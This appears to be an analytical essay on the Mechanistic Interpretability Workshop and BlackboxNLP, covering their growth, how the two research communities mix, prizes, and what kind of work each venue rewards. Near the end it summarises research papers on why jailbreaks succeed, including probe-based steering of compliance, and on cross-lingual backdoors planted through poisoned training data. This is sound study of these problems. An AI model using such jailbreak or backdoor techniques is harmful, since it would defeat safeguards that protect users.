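The change in the rules can't account for most of this increase. Suppose ICML accepted 27% of its submissions in 2026, as it did in 2025, and that 3.5% of the accepted papers were about interpretability, the share of ICLR's 2026 submissions listed under explainable AI. That would be about 225 papers. Even if all their authors also wanted to present at the workshop, the remaining 575 or so submissions would be four times the 2024 total. Probably only a minority did, and if it was a third, the remaining submissions would be five times the 2024 total.

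Part of the growth since 2024 may have come from more people learning that the workshop existed, since a first edition has no track record or mailing list. This is less likely to explain why growth sped up after the second edition. AI tools that make papers easier to write are a more likely explanation. They would have raised ICML's total too, so the comparison with ICML already removes some of their effect. It may not remove all of it, because a four-page non-archival paper is easier to write with AI than a full conference paper is.

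Authors also submitted more papers each, so the number of papers grew faster than the number of people submitting them. People who were first author of several submissions accounted for about 6% of the total in 2024 and 19% in 2026.

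## Did the workshops draw researchers from outside the subfield?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has included people from the older NLP interpretability community since its first edition, but BlackboxNLP regulars who attend it don't make the subfield larger. There is much less evidence that the workshop drew researchers from the rest of machine learning, mainly because nobody seems to have published where its authors and attendees came from.

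### How two groups came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to the MI community's move from image models to language models in 2021. Breaking networks down into circuits had been a departure in image research, where most people used methods that highlighted important pixels. It was much less of a departure in language research, because researchers at ACL and BlackboxNLP had borrowed those methods only occasionally and had spent years studying neurons, attention heads and hidden states.

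The newcomers could easily have missed this work. Saphra had earlier found that, at ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Someone who learned machine learning from ICML papers would have seen a lot of vision research but little about language. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability probably made this worse, since their reading lists on language models often start in 2021 or 2022.

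By 2023, NLP researchers were complaining in public. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts by six people. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, calling it important, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and improved baselines.

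There is a good deal of truth in these complaints. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder and finds a feature that is active whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researcher has to change it and see whether the predictions change, as Giulianelli and colleagues did with a probe in 2018. A newcomer who had read the BlackboxNLP papers could have run this check from the start. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, and that recent proposals to check autoencoders by intervening on the model repeat the earlier solution.

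But the MI community did more than rediscover old results. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, whereas research on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this excited NLP researchers too. They chose the six posts themselves, and they belong to the group that was complaining. But they discussed the paper with Nanda and Olah, whom they thank, so at least two leading MI researchers had a chance to object.

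It also wasn't always clear who belonged to which group. The paper Belinkov criticised appears to be the "representation engineering" paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and their co-authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it as an example of the MI community ignoring earlier work. But the organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop called representation engineering a strong *non-mechanistic* baseline that mechanistic methods should try to beat in a fair comparison.

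### Attempts to bring them together

In 2023, Belinkov asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He thought meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

That December, BlackboxNLP's organisers gave mechanistic interpretability a prominent place in the programme. The day ended with an hour-long panel on the subject. Antoine Bosselut, one of the two invited speakers, used the phrase in the title of his talk, and one of the eight talks on accepted papers was for a paper by Nanda and two co-authors.

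BlackboxNLP didn't draw many mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers. In the slides for their talk there in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the MI community "rarely attend" ACL's conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. They also asked the audience to raise their hands if they identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then with the MI community. The result would have been one of the few direct measurements of who attends these workshops, but they don't appear to have published it.

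ACL's old limits on posting papers online could reasonably explain why MI researchers stayed away from its main conferences, but they are a poor explanation for avoiding BlackboxNLP. The BlackboxNLP (2023) call for papers allowed papers that were already online, no matter when they were posted. It also let authors submit an archival paper to another venue at the same time, if that venue agreed. Some researchers may have assumed that ACL's rule applied to the workshop too, but most MI researchers probably expected to find the people they wanted to talk to at ICML and NeurIPS.

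BlackboxNLP received 66 submissions in 2023, according to its proceedings, fewer than the 75 or 76 it received in 2018, although interest in language models had grown greatly. The organisers accepted 29 full papers and 17 abstracts, and gave poster space to another 19 papers from Findings.

### A count of shared names

The count below uses public lists to give a rough measure of how far the two communities had mixed at the MI Workshop. It covers everyone who organised the 2024 or 2025 edition, gave an invited talk, or sat on the 2024 panel. A person has an "ACL record" if, before the edition in question, they had published at BlackboxNLP or another ACL venue, or had helped to run BlackboxNLP. These records come mainly from the BlackboxNLP 2023 programme.

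| Edition and role | People | With an ACL record | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 organisers | 7 | 3 | Geiger, Geva, Nanda |
| 2024 invited speakers | 3 | 0 found | |
| 2024 panellists | 4 | 2 | Geiger, Saphra |
| 2025 organisers | 14 | 5 | Geiger, Lee, Nanda, Wattenberg, Wiegreffe |
| 2025 invited speakers | 3 | 0 found | |
| Everyone, counted once | 24 | 7 | |

Atticus Geiger co-wrote a full paper at BlackboxNLP 2023 on testing verbal explanations of neurons. Mor Geva co-wrote an abstract there, and EMNLP (2023) lists her paper on how language models recall facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe co-edited the 2022 proceedings and served on the 2023 programme committee. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg are in the table for one paper they wrote together.

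The 2025 total combines two differing lists of organisers. The workshop's website lists 13 and NeurIPS lists 12. The NeurIPS list includes Wiegreffe, who isn't on the website, and leaves out the operations lead and the London director of MATS. Wiegreffe may have joined the proposal and then withdrawn, or the website may be incomplete. Without her, the count is six of 23.

Seven of the 24 names is 29%, but the true share is probably higher because a search of every ACL venue would likely add names. For the same reason, the zeros for invited speakers may be undercounts. However, Nanda was already a leading MI researcher when he published at BlackboxNLP, so he was visiting the older community from MI. Excluding the paper he wrote with Lee and Wattenberg leaves four names.

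Four or seven people out of 24 is enough to show that the organisers deliberately included the older community. It is weak evidence about the audience, because organisers choose whom they invite. Saphra could have spoken on the panel even if no other NLP researchers had attended. The mixing also began before the workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that other MI meetings, including the one at MIT in 2023, had longstanding NLP interpretability researchers among their speakers.

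### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

BlackboxNLP's submissions rose from 66 in 2023 to 99 in 2025, after five years without clear growth. Some of the additional authors may have come from the mechanistic interpretability community, but research on language models was growing quickly everywhere, so other explanations are at least as likely.

The methods have converged. The full papers at BlackboxNLP in 2025 included a software library for finding circuits of sparse features and a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Another paper used research on induction heads to help models learn better from examples in a prompt. It trained a model's attention to focus on the correct labels among the examples and away from the wrong ones, instead of training the model on its final answers. The paper reports better results than earlier methods with about 0.01% of the data.

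Shared methods are only weak evidence that the people are mixing. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the two communities used similar methods all along, which is why the lack of contact was frustrating. The benchmark for BlackboxNLP's 2025 shared task is better evidence, because it was explicitly about mechanistic interpretability and Wiegreffe was one of its creators. The LessWrong posts on BlackboxNLP's 2026 reading list are further evidence of mixing.

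Some evidence points the other way. Of the six organisers the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop listed for 2026, only Nanda and Lee appear in the count above as having an ACL record, both through their joint paper. Geiger and Wiegreffe are not on the list. The INTERPLAY workshop's *Schedule* for October 2025 names five round-table moderators, none of whom is among the 24 people counted at the MI Workshop. Two of the five, John Hewitt and Kanishka Misra, had been on BlackboxNLP's programme committee in 2023. INTERPLAY was a small event, and workshops can be expected to differ somewhat in their guests, but the two communities clearly hadn't merged.

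The gap between NLP interpretability researchers and the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community has probably narrowed more in what they read and which tools they use than in which meetings they attend. In 2024, NLP interpretability researchers were still more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory, while the MI community paid more attention to circuits and to how models change during training.

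### Researchers from the rest of machine learning

No attendee survey for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop appears to be public, though the organisers may have some answers from a feedback form linked on the 2025 website. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno don't break down their 2025 attendance figure by background, and no one seems to have analysed workshop authors' affiliations or earlier publications.

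Affiliations alone wouldn't be strong evidence either way, because a large university or company employs both people who have worked on interpretability for years and people who have never worked on it.

That leaves indirect evidence, such as how the organisers advertised the workshop. *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* (2024), a LessWrong thread, includes Nanda's announcement of the first edition. He welcomed anything that would help people understand a model's internals, even if it wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, and asked readers to tell others who might be interested. One reader asked whether he could submit a paper about software he had written to help machine learning researchers inspect a network during training, since it wasn't directly research on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda thought it would fit, and advised him to write the paper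 so that a mechanistic interpretability researcher would want to use the software.

This exchange fits with the workshop drawing people in, but the reader wasn't very far outside the subfield, since he was already on LessWrong and building tools for looking inside networks. An optimisation researcher who doesn't read LessWrong would have had to hear about the workshop some other way, perhaps from Nanda's Twitter thread or ICML's programme.

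Some of the organisers' later efforts were aimed at people already in the subfield. Before the 2025 edition, they used their newsletter, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, to advertise a public directory of people at NeurIPS who "do mech interp research", so that they could arrange to meet earlier in the week instead of waiting for the workshop on the last day. In their call for submissions, the organisers also looked for reviewers who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. Both are sensible ways to run a specialist meeting, and they fit the account that the workshop mainly gathered committed researchers. They aren't strong evidence for it, because anyone with a workshop ticket could still attend.

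The invited speakers add a little support for that account. Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann, two of the three keynote speakers in December 2025, had both given invited talks at Actionable Interpretability that July, according to ICML's programme. People who followed interpretability workshops could have heard them both twice. But well-known speakers get many invitations, and newcomers might prefer them to obscure ones.

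CogInterp, a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, was a more direct attempt to reach another discipline. It was meant to bring together cognitive scientists and people who interpret AI models. Its organisers thought AI researchers had been slow to adopt the theories and methods of cognitive science, partly because the two communities were separate. A workshop like this is probably more likely to attract outsiders than one named after a single subfield, because a psychologist can come as an expert in half of its subject. Its organisers included established interpretability researchers, such as Ellie Pavlick, who had co-presented the interpretability tutorial at ACL 2020. Without figures on its audience, we can't tell whether the approach worked.

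### Why submission totals don't help

Given how fast submissions to the MI Workshop rose, it is tempting to conclude that many new people had arrived. But the number of papers doesn't even determine the number of people. If S is the number of submissions, a the average number of authors per paper, and r the average number of papers per author, the number of different people is

P = S × a / r

Suppose that papers averaged four authors in both 2024 and 2025, and that authors averaged 1.1 papers each in 2024. Then the 143 submissions in 2024 came from about 520 people. If authors still averaged 1.1 papers in 2025, the 320 submissions that year came from about 1,160 people, more than twice as many. If they averaged 1.6, the submissions came from 800 people, only 54% more than in 2024. These averages are invented, but the number of papers per author may well have risen, since more people were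 first author of several submissions by 2026.

Even an exact value for P wouldn't show where the new people came from. In the example with 800 people, the new people, at least 280 of them, could all be students in laboratories that had submitted papers the year before, BlackboxNLP regulars trying another venue, or researchers from optimisation and computer vision. Only the last group would be mainstream researchers.

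The question is even harder to answer because researchers have changed what they call their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers increasingly describe their work as mechanistic interpretability because the MI community has so much energy, money and interest from students. Researchers who would have sent a probing study to BlackboxNLP in 2022 could have sent it to the MI Workshop in 2025 with a slightly different introduction, which would have increased the workshop's submissions without bringing anyone new into interpretability.

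### People with no earlier field

Many newcomers to interpretability were probably just starting out in research rather than moving from another field. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the MATS programme as a key way in, since 2021, for people from outside machine learning. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as saying that people who haven't yet started a PhD are most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Similarly, *is interpretability for control or for science*, written by an attendee, reports the impression that many new researchers were inspired by mechanistic interpretability, which is often motivated by the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

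These people came from outside the subfield, but they weren't mainstream researchers, since they had no earlier work or usual venues elsewhere. They may add more to the size of the subfield than a few converts from optimisation would. But the workshops probably didn't attract most of them. The organisers of the first MI Workshop wrote that introductory guides, coding tutorials for beginners and free software had contributed significantly to the field's rapid growth. If a student learns to find circuits from an online tutorial in January and presents a poster in July, the tutorial drew her in, though the chance to present may be part of why she stays.

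University researchers had also started to join before there was a workshop to attract them. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarises discussions between MI researchers from five organisations, none of them a university (Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind), and some independent researchers. By the time the first workshop was announced less than two years later, most of its organisers were academics. Conjecture covered only one set of conversations, so it may have missed academics who were already active, but the organisers must have become interested in the subject before the workshop took place.

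## Did the workshops give the subfield legitimacy, or reflect what it already had?

When Neel Nanda announced the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2024, he called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". A lagging indicator changes only after the thing it tracks has changed. If Nanda was right, machine learning researchers had largely accepted the subject before ICML hosted the workshop.

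Nanda was promoting the workshop, so he had a reason to describe the field as legitimate, but he had no obvious reason to play down the workshop's contribution, which makes that part of his remark more credible. He still expected the workshop to achieve something, since he called it a good chance for field building in the same announcement.

### Two theories of how meetings matter

Some sociologists give meetings a more active role. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) examines how new schools of thought win followers and prestige. It defines a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. The theory has four propositions, which the blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main ideas of their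 field. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as money and jobs, if its members have places to meet potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in terms that other researchers care about. These meeting places include conferences, laboratories, research retreats and university departments.

Some mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers seem to have sought legitimacy. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Chris Olah's memory of a walk with a senior colleague at Google Brain who, put off by saliency maps, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit." Olah wanted a name that would persuade people like this to reconsider his work. Nanda later wrote that he was putting a lot of effort into revising a study for academic readers because he hoped to interest them in MI.

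Frickel and Gross would therefore expect MI to gain ground once its members could meet potential recruits regularly. But they meant sustained contact, and a workshop lasts a day. A laboratory or a training programme such as MATS offers much more of it, so by their theory the workshops should have helped only modestly.

Lampel and Meyer think single meetings can matter more. *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) describes short gatherings where people from different organisations exchange information, make contacts and earn reputations they can use elsewhere. One example is the first investment conference on nanotechnology, which helped turn a scientific technology into a recognised commercial sector. Lampel and Meyer expect such events to set standards and fix a shared vocabulary in a young field, with more effort going into reinforcing existing beliefs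 and practices once the field is mature.

They also say that these events are both products and drivers of a field. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any order of events fits it. Better evidence would be a change that started at a meeting. For example, in the 1980s two rival groups promoted different cochlear implants, one with a single electrode and the other with several. They argued bitterly at two professional meetings, and the dispute ended at a third conference, which the US National Institutes of Health held to set a standard.

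Nobody gave the MI Workshop that sort of authority, and it looks more like what Lampel and Meyer call an event with a weak mandate, where people influence the field indirectly by meeting, talking and starting projects together. In 2024 its organisers hoped to clarify the field's goals and were unhappy that industry and academia used different terms. A few months later, Saphra, who had sat on the workshop's panel, and Wiegreffe still counted four meanings of "mechanistic".

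Both theories rest mainly on case studies. In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel said a case study can't produce general knowledge by itself, and that he wanted more comparisons between fields. So the theories are more useful for deciding what to look for than for inferring what the workshops must have done.

### Main-conference papers before July 2024

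The order of events mostly supports Nanda. The table lists nine of the papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, and is far from complete. The main conferences had accepted all nine before the first MI Workshop met. The last column names any authors who organised the 2024 workshop, spoke there or sat on its panel.

| Conference | Paper | Subject | People from the 2024 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models* | Which components carry gender bias | None |
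| NeurIPS 2022 | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | Where a model stores facts, and how to change them | Bau |
| ICLR 2023 | *Progress Measures for Grokking* | How a small network does addition | Chan, Nanda |
| ICLR 2023 | *Interpretability in the Wild* | A circuit in GPT-2 for choosing the right name | Conmy |
| ICLR 2023 | *Omnigrok* | Why networks sometimes generalise late in training | Tegmark |
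| ICLR 2024 | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* | Separating a model's features | None |
| ICLR 2024 | *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* | How activation patching can mislead | Geiger, Nanda |
| ICLR 2024 | *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* | Components that serve more than one task | None |
| ICML 2024 | *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* | What it means for a concept to be a direction | None |

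Four of the workshop's seven organisers appear in the last column, and a fifth, Mor Geva, had published related work at EMNLP 2023. Most of the organisers had therefore already had this kind of research accepted at main conferences when they asked ICML for a workshop.

*Progress Measures for Grokking* is a good example of what reviewers would accept more than a year before the workshop. Nanda and his co-authors trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, and only much later learned to add pairs it had not seen. This delayed improvement is called grokking. By studying the weights and activations, the researchers worked out the network's method:

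1. The network represents each number as an angle, so that the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network uses several values of k at once.
2. It combines the two numbers using the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer.

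They then used this explanation to track how the method developed during training, and found that the network had been building it gradually before the sudden improvement. This is mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, and the paper's full title includes the phrase. Omnigrok is a less clear case because it is about how training proceeds rather than about a circuit. It is on the list mainly because of who wrote it.

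Researchers had published similar work even earlier under other names. At ICLR 2019, for example, Anthony Bau and colleagues identified individual neurons that matter in a translation system and used them to control its output.

A few accepted papers don't prove that reviewers treated the subject like any other, because nobody knows how many similar papers they rejected. A broader count suggests that the subject was common, though. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617 papers on explaining models from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. A language model classed 19% of them, about 117, as mechanistic interpretability, making it the second most common topic after concept-based explanations. The categories overlap, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 classifications they checked by hand.

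The last conference in that count, NeurIPS 2024, took place after the workshop, but its submission deadline was 22 May 2024, so researchers had written all of these papers before the workshop met. The three conferences published about 15,600 papers in those two years, and around 0.75% of them were on mechanistic interpretability. That share is small, but it amounts to more than a hundred papers at the main conferences, so the topic was publishable without the workshop.

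According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many members of the older NLP interpretability community had struggled to find an audience, and ACL opened its interpretability track only after BlackboxNLP had met twice. They still describe the track as a reflection of the field's success. But BlackboxNLP had more opportunity to add legitimacy than the MI Workshop did, because NLP interpretability was less established when its workshop began.

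### Did acceptance rise faster afterwards?

If the MI Workshop made the topic easier to publish, growth should have sped up after July 2024, but the figures are too rough to show whether it did. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The count tripled in 2023 and rose about 2.6-fold in 2024, which shows no acceleration, but the numbers are tiny and the search evidently missed most of the relevant papers.

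In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tracked topics in papers from five conferences (ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and CVPR). They found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, the first full year after the workshop. This followed 3.7-fold growth, which implies a starting point of about 27 papers.

This growth was much faster than the growth of the conferences' combined output, which rose by 38% between 2024 and 2025 and by 63% between 2023 and 2025. But the same analysis found that papers with a language-model keyword rose almost fourfold, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability is now mostly about language models, so even without a workshop it would probably have grown a lot as they became the main subject of machine learning.

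The count also depends on labels, because Khanbayov and Kurban assigned topics by keyword, and some researchers have started calling the same kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Wider use of the label would be a sign of legitimacy, since people don't usually adopt a label that hurts their chances with reviewers, but it wouldn't show that the workshop was the cause.

### What a place at ICML certifies

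ICML's choice of workshops is more direct evidence of approval from outside. Neu and Paquette, the workshop chairs for 2026, don't specialise in interpretability. Gergely Neu works mainly on the theory of reinforcement learning and online learning, and Courtney Paquette on optimisation. They received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and chose between them in two rounds:

1. One of the two chairs read each proposal and removed those with practical faults, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unrealistic schedule or unclear roles for the organisers. They also removed topics that didn't seem relevant to ICML's audience. About 70 proposals remained.
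2. They grouped these proposals by topic and compared similar ones side by side. After reading all of them again, they settled on 44 in several video calls.

The chairs accepted 18% of the proposals, while ICML accepted 27% of papers in 2025. The lower rate doesn't make accepting a workshop a stronger endorsement than accepting a paper. Paper reviewers are supposed to judge whether a paper's claims hold up, whereas the chairs were judging whether an event would run well and interest people. They didn't need to decide whether mechanistic interpretability works. Someone who considers circuits a dead end could reasonably approve a workshop on them, especially one with a debate about the field's direction.

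Selection in the second round also depended on what else people had proposed. At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in their titles, and the chairs accepted only a handful of these to leave room for other topics. The chairs haven't said how many proposals were about interpretability, so we can't tell whether the MI Workshop was chosen over several similar proposals or had few close competitors. They acknowledged that some of the final decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists".

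A returning series had no automatic advantage over a new group with the same topic. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno supported their proposal for a third MI Workshop by calling the first two highly successful and citing attendance at the second. This is the clearest case of people using a reputation earned at one event elsewhere, as Lampel and Meyer would expect, but they used it to get another workshop. It is harder to say whether anyone used such a reputation to get a job or have a paper accepted.

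A place in the programme is a moderate endorsement by two chairs who research other areas. The series was accepted at two different conferences within about two years, so its success probably did not depend on one pair of chairs.

### The five honoured papers

The organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave three cash prizes and two honourable mentions. Four of those five papers later appeared at a main conference.

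*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won first prize. Kiho Park and colleagues studied how language models represent relationships between categories, such as a mammal being a kind of animal. They argued that if a model represents "animal" as a direction in its internal space, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to that direction, and they found this pattern for hundreds of concepts. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

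*InversionView*, which came second, introduced a way to read the information in a set of activations. The researchers trained a separate model to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same activations. If these inputs all contain three a's, but in different places, the activations record the number of a's but not their positions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024.

The third prize went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which was also a NeurIPS 2024 paper. It turned informal expectations of a circuit into statistical tests, such as tests of whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it includes unnecessary parts. Circuits built into models by hand did well, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

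*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, by Aaron Mueller, received an honourable mention for warning that testing a model's components separately can mislead researchers. If two attention heads can each produce the right answer alone, disabling either one changes nothing, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared at a main conference later.

The other honourable mention was *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders on models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Because they knew where every piece was, they could check whether a feature matched a fact such as "there is a knight on f3". The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024.

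Four out of five is far above the usual acceptance rate of about a quarter, but the judges were trying to pick the best papers. If each paper they picked already had an 80% chance of acceptance, we would expect four out of five to get in even if the prizes had no effect. Comparing them with papers that narrowly missed a prize would be fairer, since those were probably of similar quality.

The dates also make it unlikely that the workshop helped much. The NeurIPS 2024 deadline was a week before the workshop's deadline of 29 May, so the three NeurIPS papers were under review before anyone at the workshop had commented on them. Only Park and colleagues could have used the feedback before submitting, because ICLR's deadline was about two months after the workshop. They needed it less than most, since three of them had another paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis*, in ICML's main programme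 that week.

The workshop may have helped these papers in other ways, such as by bringing them readers and helping their authors find collaborators. Frickel told Muehlhauser that good new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ones that win have champions who build networks and alliances. A prize could help champions do that, but the effect wouldn't appear in acceptance decisions.

### Funding, posts and tutorials

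Mechanistic interpretability had funding before it had the MI Workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions in grants for it. The grants fit Frickel and Gross's point about resources, but they are weaker evidence of legitimacy, because many of these funders support the work out of concern about the risks of advanced AI and were already convinced that it mattered. A grant from a funder without that commitment would be stronger evidence.

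Nanda's small donation directly supported the vision workshop at CVPR, but he was hardly an outsider either. Yonatan Belinkov gave a tutorial at ACL 2020 while he was helping to run BlackboxNLP, but ACL could well have chosen it for his research alone.

Academic posts would be a stronger test, because a department that hires someone may be committing itself for decades. Geva and Tegmark already held university posts when they organised the 2024 workshop, so it can't have helped them get those. It would make more sense to follow the students who presented there, but many of them won't have applied for a permanent post yet.

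## What kind of work do these venues reward, and how much of it concerns safety?

BlackboxNLP gives authors a citable publication. The ACL published the full papers from the workshop's 2025 edition as *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a volume with its own ISBN and permanent online identifier. The MI Workshop mostly gives authors an audience for a poster or a talk, along with comments and perhaps some useful contacts.

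In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also paid prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250 for the three best papers. That averages about $12 for each of the 143 submissions, so it's unlikely that anyone wrote a paper for the money. Being able to mention the prize in a job application was probably worth more.

### One student's choice

Suppose a doctoral student finished a study in late April 2026, about how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. She had three main options:

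1. Submit it to the MI Workshop by 8 May and present it in Seoul in July.
2. Submit it to BlackboxNLP as an archival paper by 17 July, get an answer on 8 September and present it in Budapest in late October. If BlackboxNLP accepted it, she couldn't publish it elsewhere.
3. Try a main conference first, and send it to a later BlackboxNLP if that failed.

The MI Workshop doesn't rule out either of the other options, so she should probably go if someone will pay for the trip. It's harder to decide whether to choose BlackboxNLP now or try a main conference first.

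Let a main-conference paper be worth 1 to her and an archival workshop paper v. Let p be her chance at the main conference, and let d be the fraction of the workshop paper's value that remains after the delay. To keep things simple, assume BlackboxNLP would accept the paper in either year. Publishing there now is worth v, while trying the main conference first is worth p + (1 − p)vd. The main conference is the better first choice when

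p > v(1 − d) / (1 − vd)

If v is 0.3 and d is 0.8, she needs only an 8% chance of acceptance to make the main conference the better choice, and the large conferences accept around 20% to 27% of submissions. But if she is applying for jobs this autumn, a publication now is worth more to her and a late one much less, so v and d might both be 0.5. She would then need a 33% chance, so BlackboxNLP looks better.

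These numbers are invented. The archival workshop is the better choice for people who are short of time, as she is. It also suits papers with little chance at a main conference, such as a replication or a careful study of one construction in one language.

BlackboxNLP has made the choice less strict. Its 2026 call lets authors submit an archival paper to another venue at the same time if that venue allows it, though ACL Rolling Review, for one, doesn't. Authors can also still bring a main-conference paper to BlackboxNLP as an abstract.

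These incentives affect which papers each workshop receives, whatever its organisers prefer. The MI Workshop can attract early versions of papers that later appear at a main conference, as four of its five honoured papers in 2024 did, whereas BlackboxNLP is the final venue for its archival papers.

### What the organisers asked for

The 2024 call from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop covered practical and theoretical work. Under applications, the organisers asked whether researchers could study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and hallucinations. They also mentioned reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under basic science, they asked whether features are the same across different models, and whether circuits and features are the right way to think about a network. They also welcomed negative results and software.

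They wanted applications to beat simpler methods, such as fine-tuning or a linear probe, in what they called a "fair fight". This is a demanding standard, because a method can reveal something true about a model and still be a poor way to change it. However, reviewers judged papers on originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop, not on usefulness.

None of the sixteen topics in BlackboxNLP's 2026 call is explicitly a safety problem, though several could cover one, including failures of language models, memorisation and steering. One topic is turning interpretability findings into practical solutions for "key challenges in NLP". The organisers didn't include this in the list of topics in their 2025 preface, so they may be paying more attention to usefulness than before.

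The organisers of BlackboxNLP and the MI Workshop both asked for comparisons, but of different kinds. Suppose a researcher finds a set of features in a model that detects 90% of jailbreaks. For BlackboxNLP's special track on replications, she should repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the features do equally well there, they reveal little about what the model learned. For the MI Workshop, a fair comparison would be with a linear probe trained on the same examples. If the probe detects 95% of jailbreaks, an engineer would use it instead, even though her features may be real.

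### Four papers out of 28

Accepted papers are better evidence of what a workshop rewards than its call for papers, which lists what the organisers hope to receive. Here, a paper counts as safety-related if its title or abstract names a safety problem, such as deception, jailbreaks or harmful output. By this simple rule, 4 of the 28 full papers that BlackboxNLP accepted in 2025 (14%) are safety-related. The table lists these four and three others that came close to meeting the rule.

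| Subject of the paper | Problem in the title or abstract | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| What makes jailbreaks work | Jailbreaks | Yes |
| Backdoors that spread between languages | Attackers who poison training data | Yes |
| Stopping leaks of email addresses | Leaks of personal data | Yes, borderline |
| Unintelligible machine-generated prompts | Jailbreaking, as a reason for the study | Yes, borderline |
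| Language models as judges of other models' text | Bias towards long or authoritative answers | No, borderline |
| Explaining speech translation | Choice of grammatical gender | No, borderline |
| Predicting types in computer code | Errors after harmless edits to the code | No, borderline |

Excluding the borderline papers lowers the count to two (7%), and including all of them raises it to seven (25%). Another reader might well classify one or two papers differently, but on any reasonable reading most of the programme was about other topics, such as arithmetic, grammar or the quality of the methods.

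The jailbreak study, by Kirch and colleagues, is the clearest case. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether an attempt would succeed. The probes did well on the types of attack they were trained on but poorly on others, which suggests that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to alter the hidden states, which made the model more or less likely to comply. The MI Workshop's organisers had asked for this kind of application in 2024, and BlackboxNLP published the study as an archival paper.

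Beniwal and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model's training data. They found that poisoning the data in one language could also create a backdoor in others, because the model represents the languages in a shared space. Someone who checked only the English training data could therefore miss a backdoor that works in English.

The paper on machine-generated prompts shows how generous the rule is. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention jailbreaking as one reason to care about strings that look like nonsense to people but reliably produce a particular output, but their findings are mostly about how the strings work. The last token matters a great deal and often makes sense, while other tokens are replaceable filler.

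The non-archival abstracts are similar. Judging by titles alone, 4 of the 26 (15%) are about sycophancy or misalignment, and a broader definition of safety would add four more, on toxicity, manipulation, privacy and fairness. So there is no sign that researchers kept their safety work for the non-archival part of the programme.

### The prize papers of 2024

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop honoured five papers in 2024, none of which mentions a safety problem in its title. They are about how models represent categories, how to read a model's activations, and how far to trust the methods for finding circuits and features. The organisers had asked for applications to real problems, but the prizes went to basic science and better methods.

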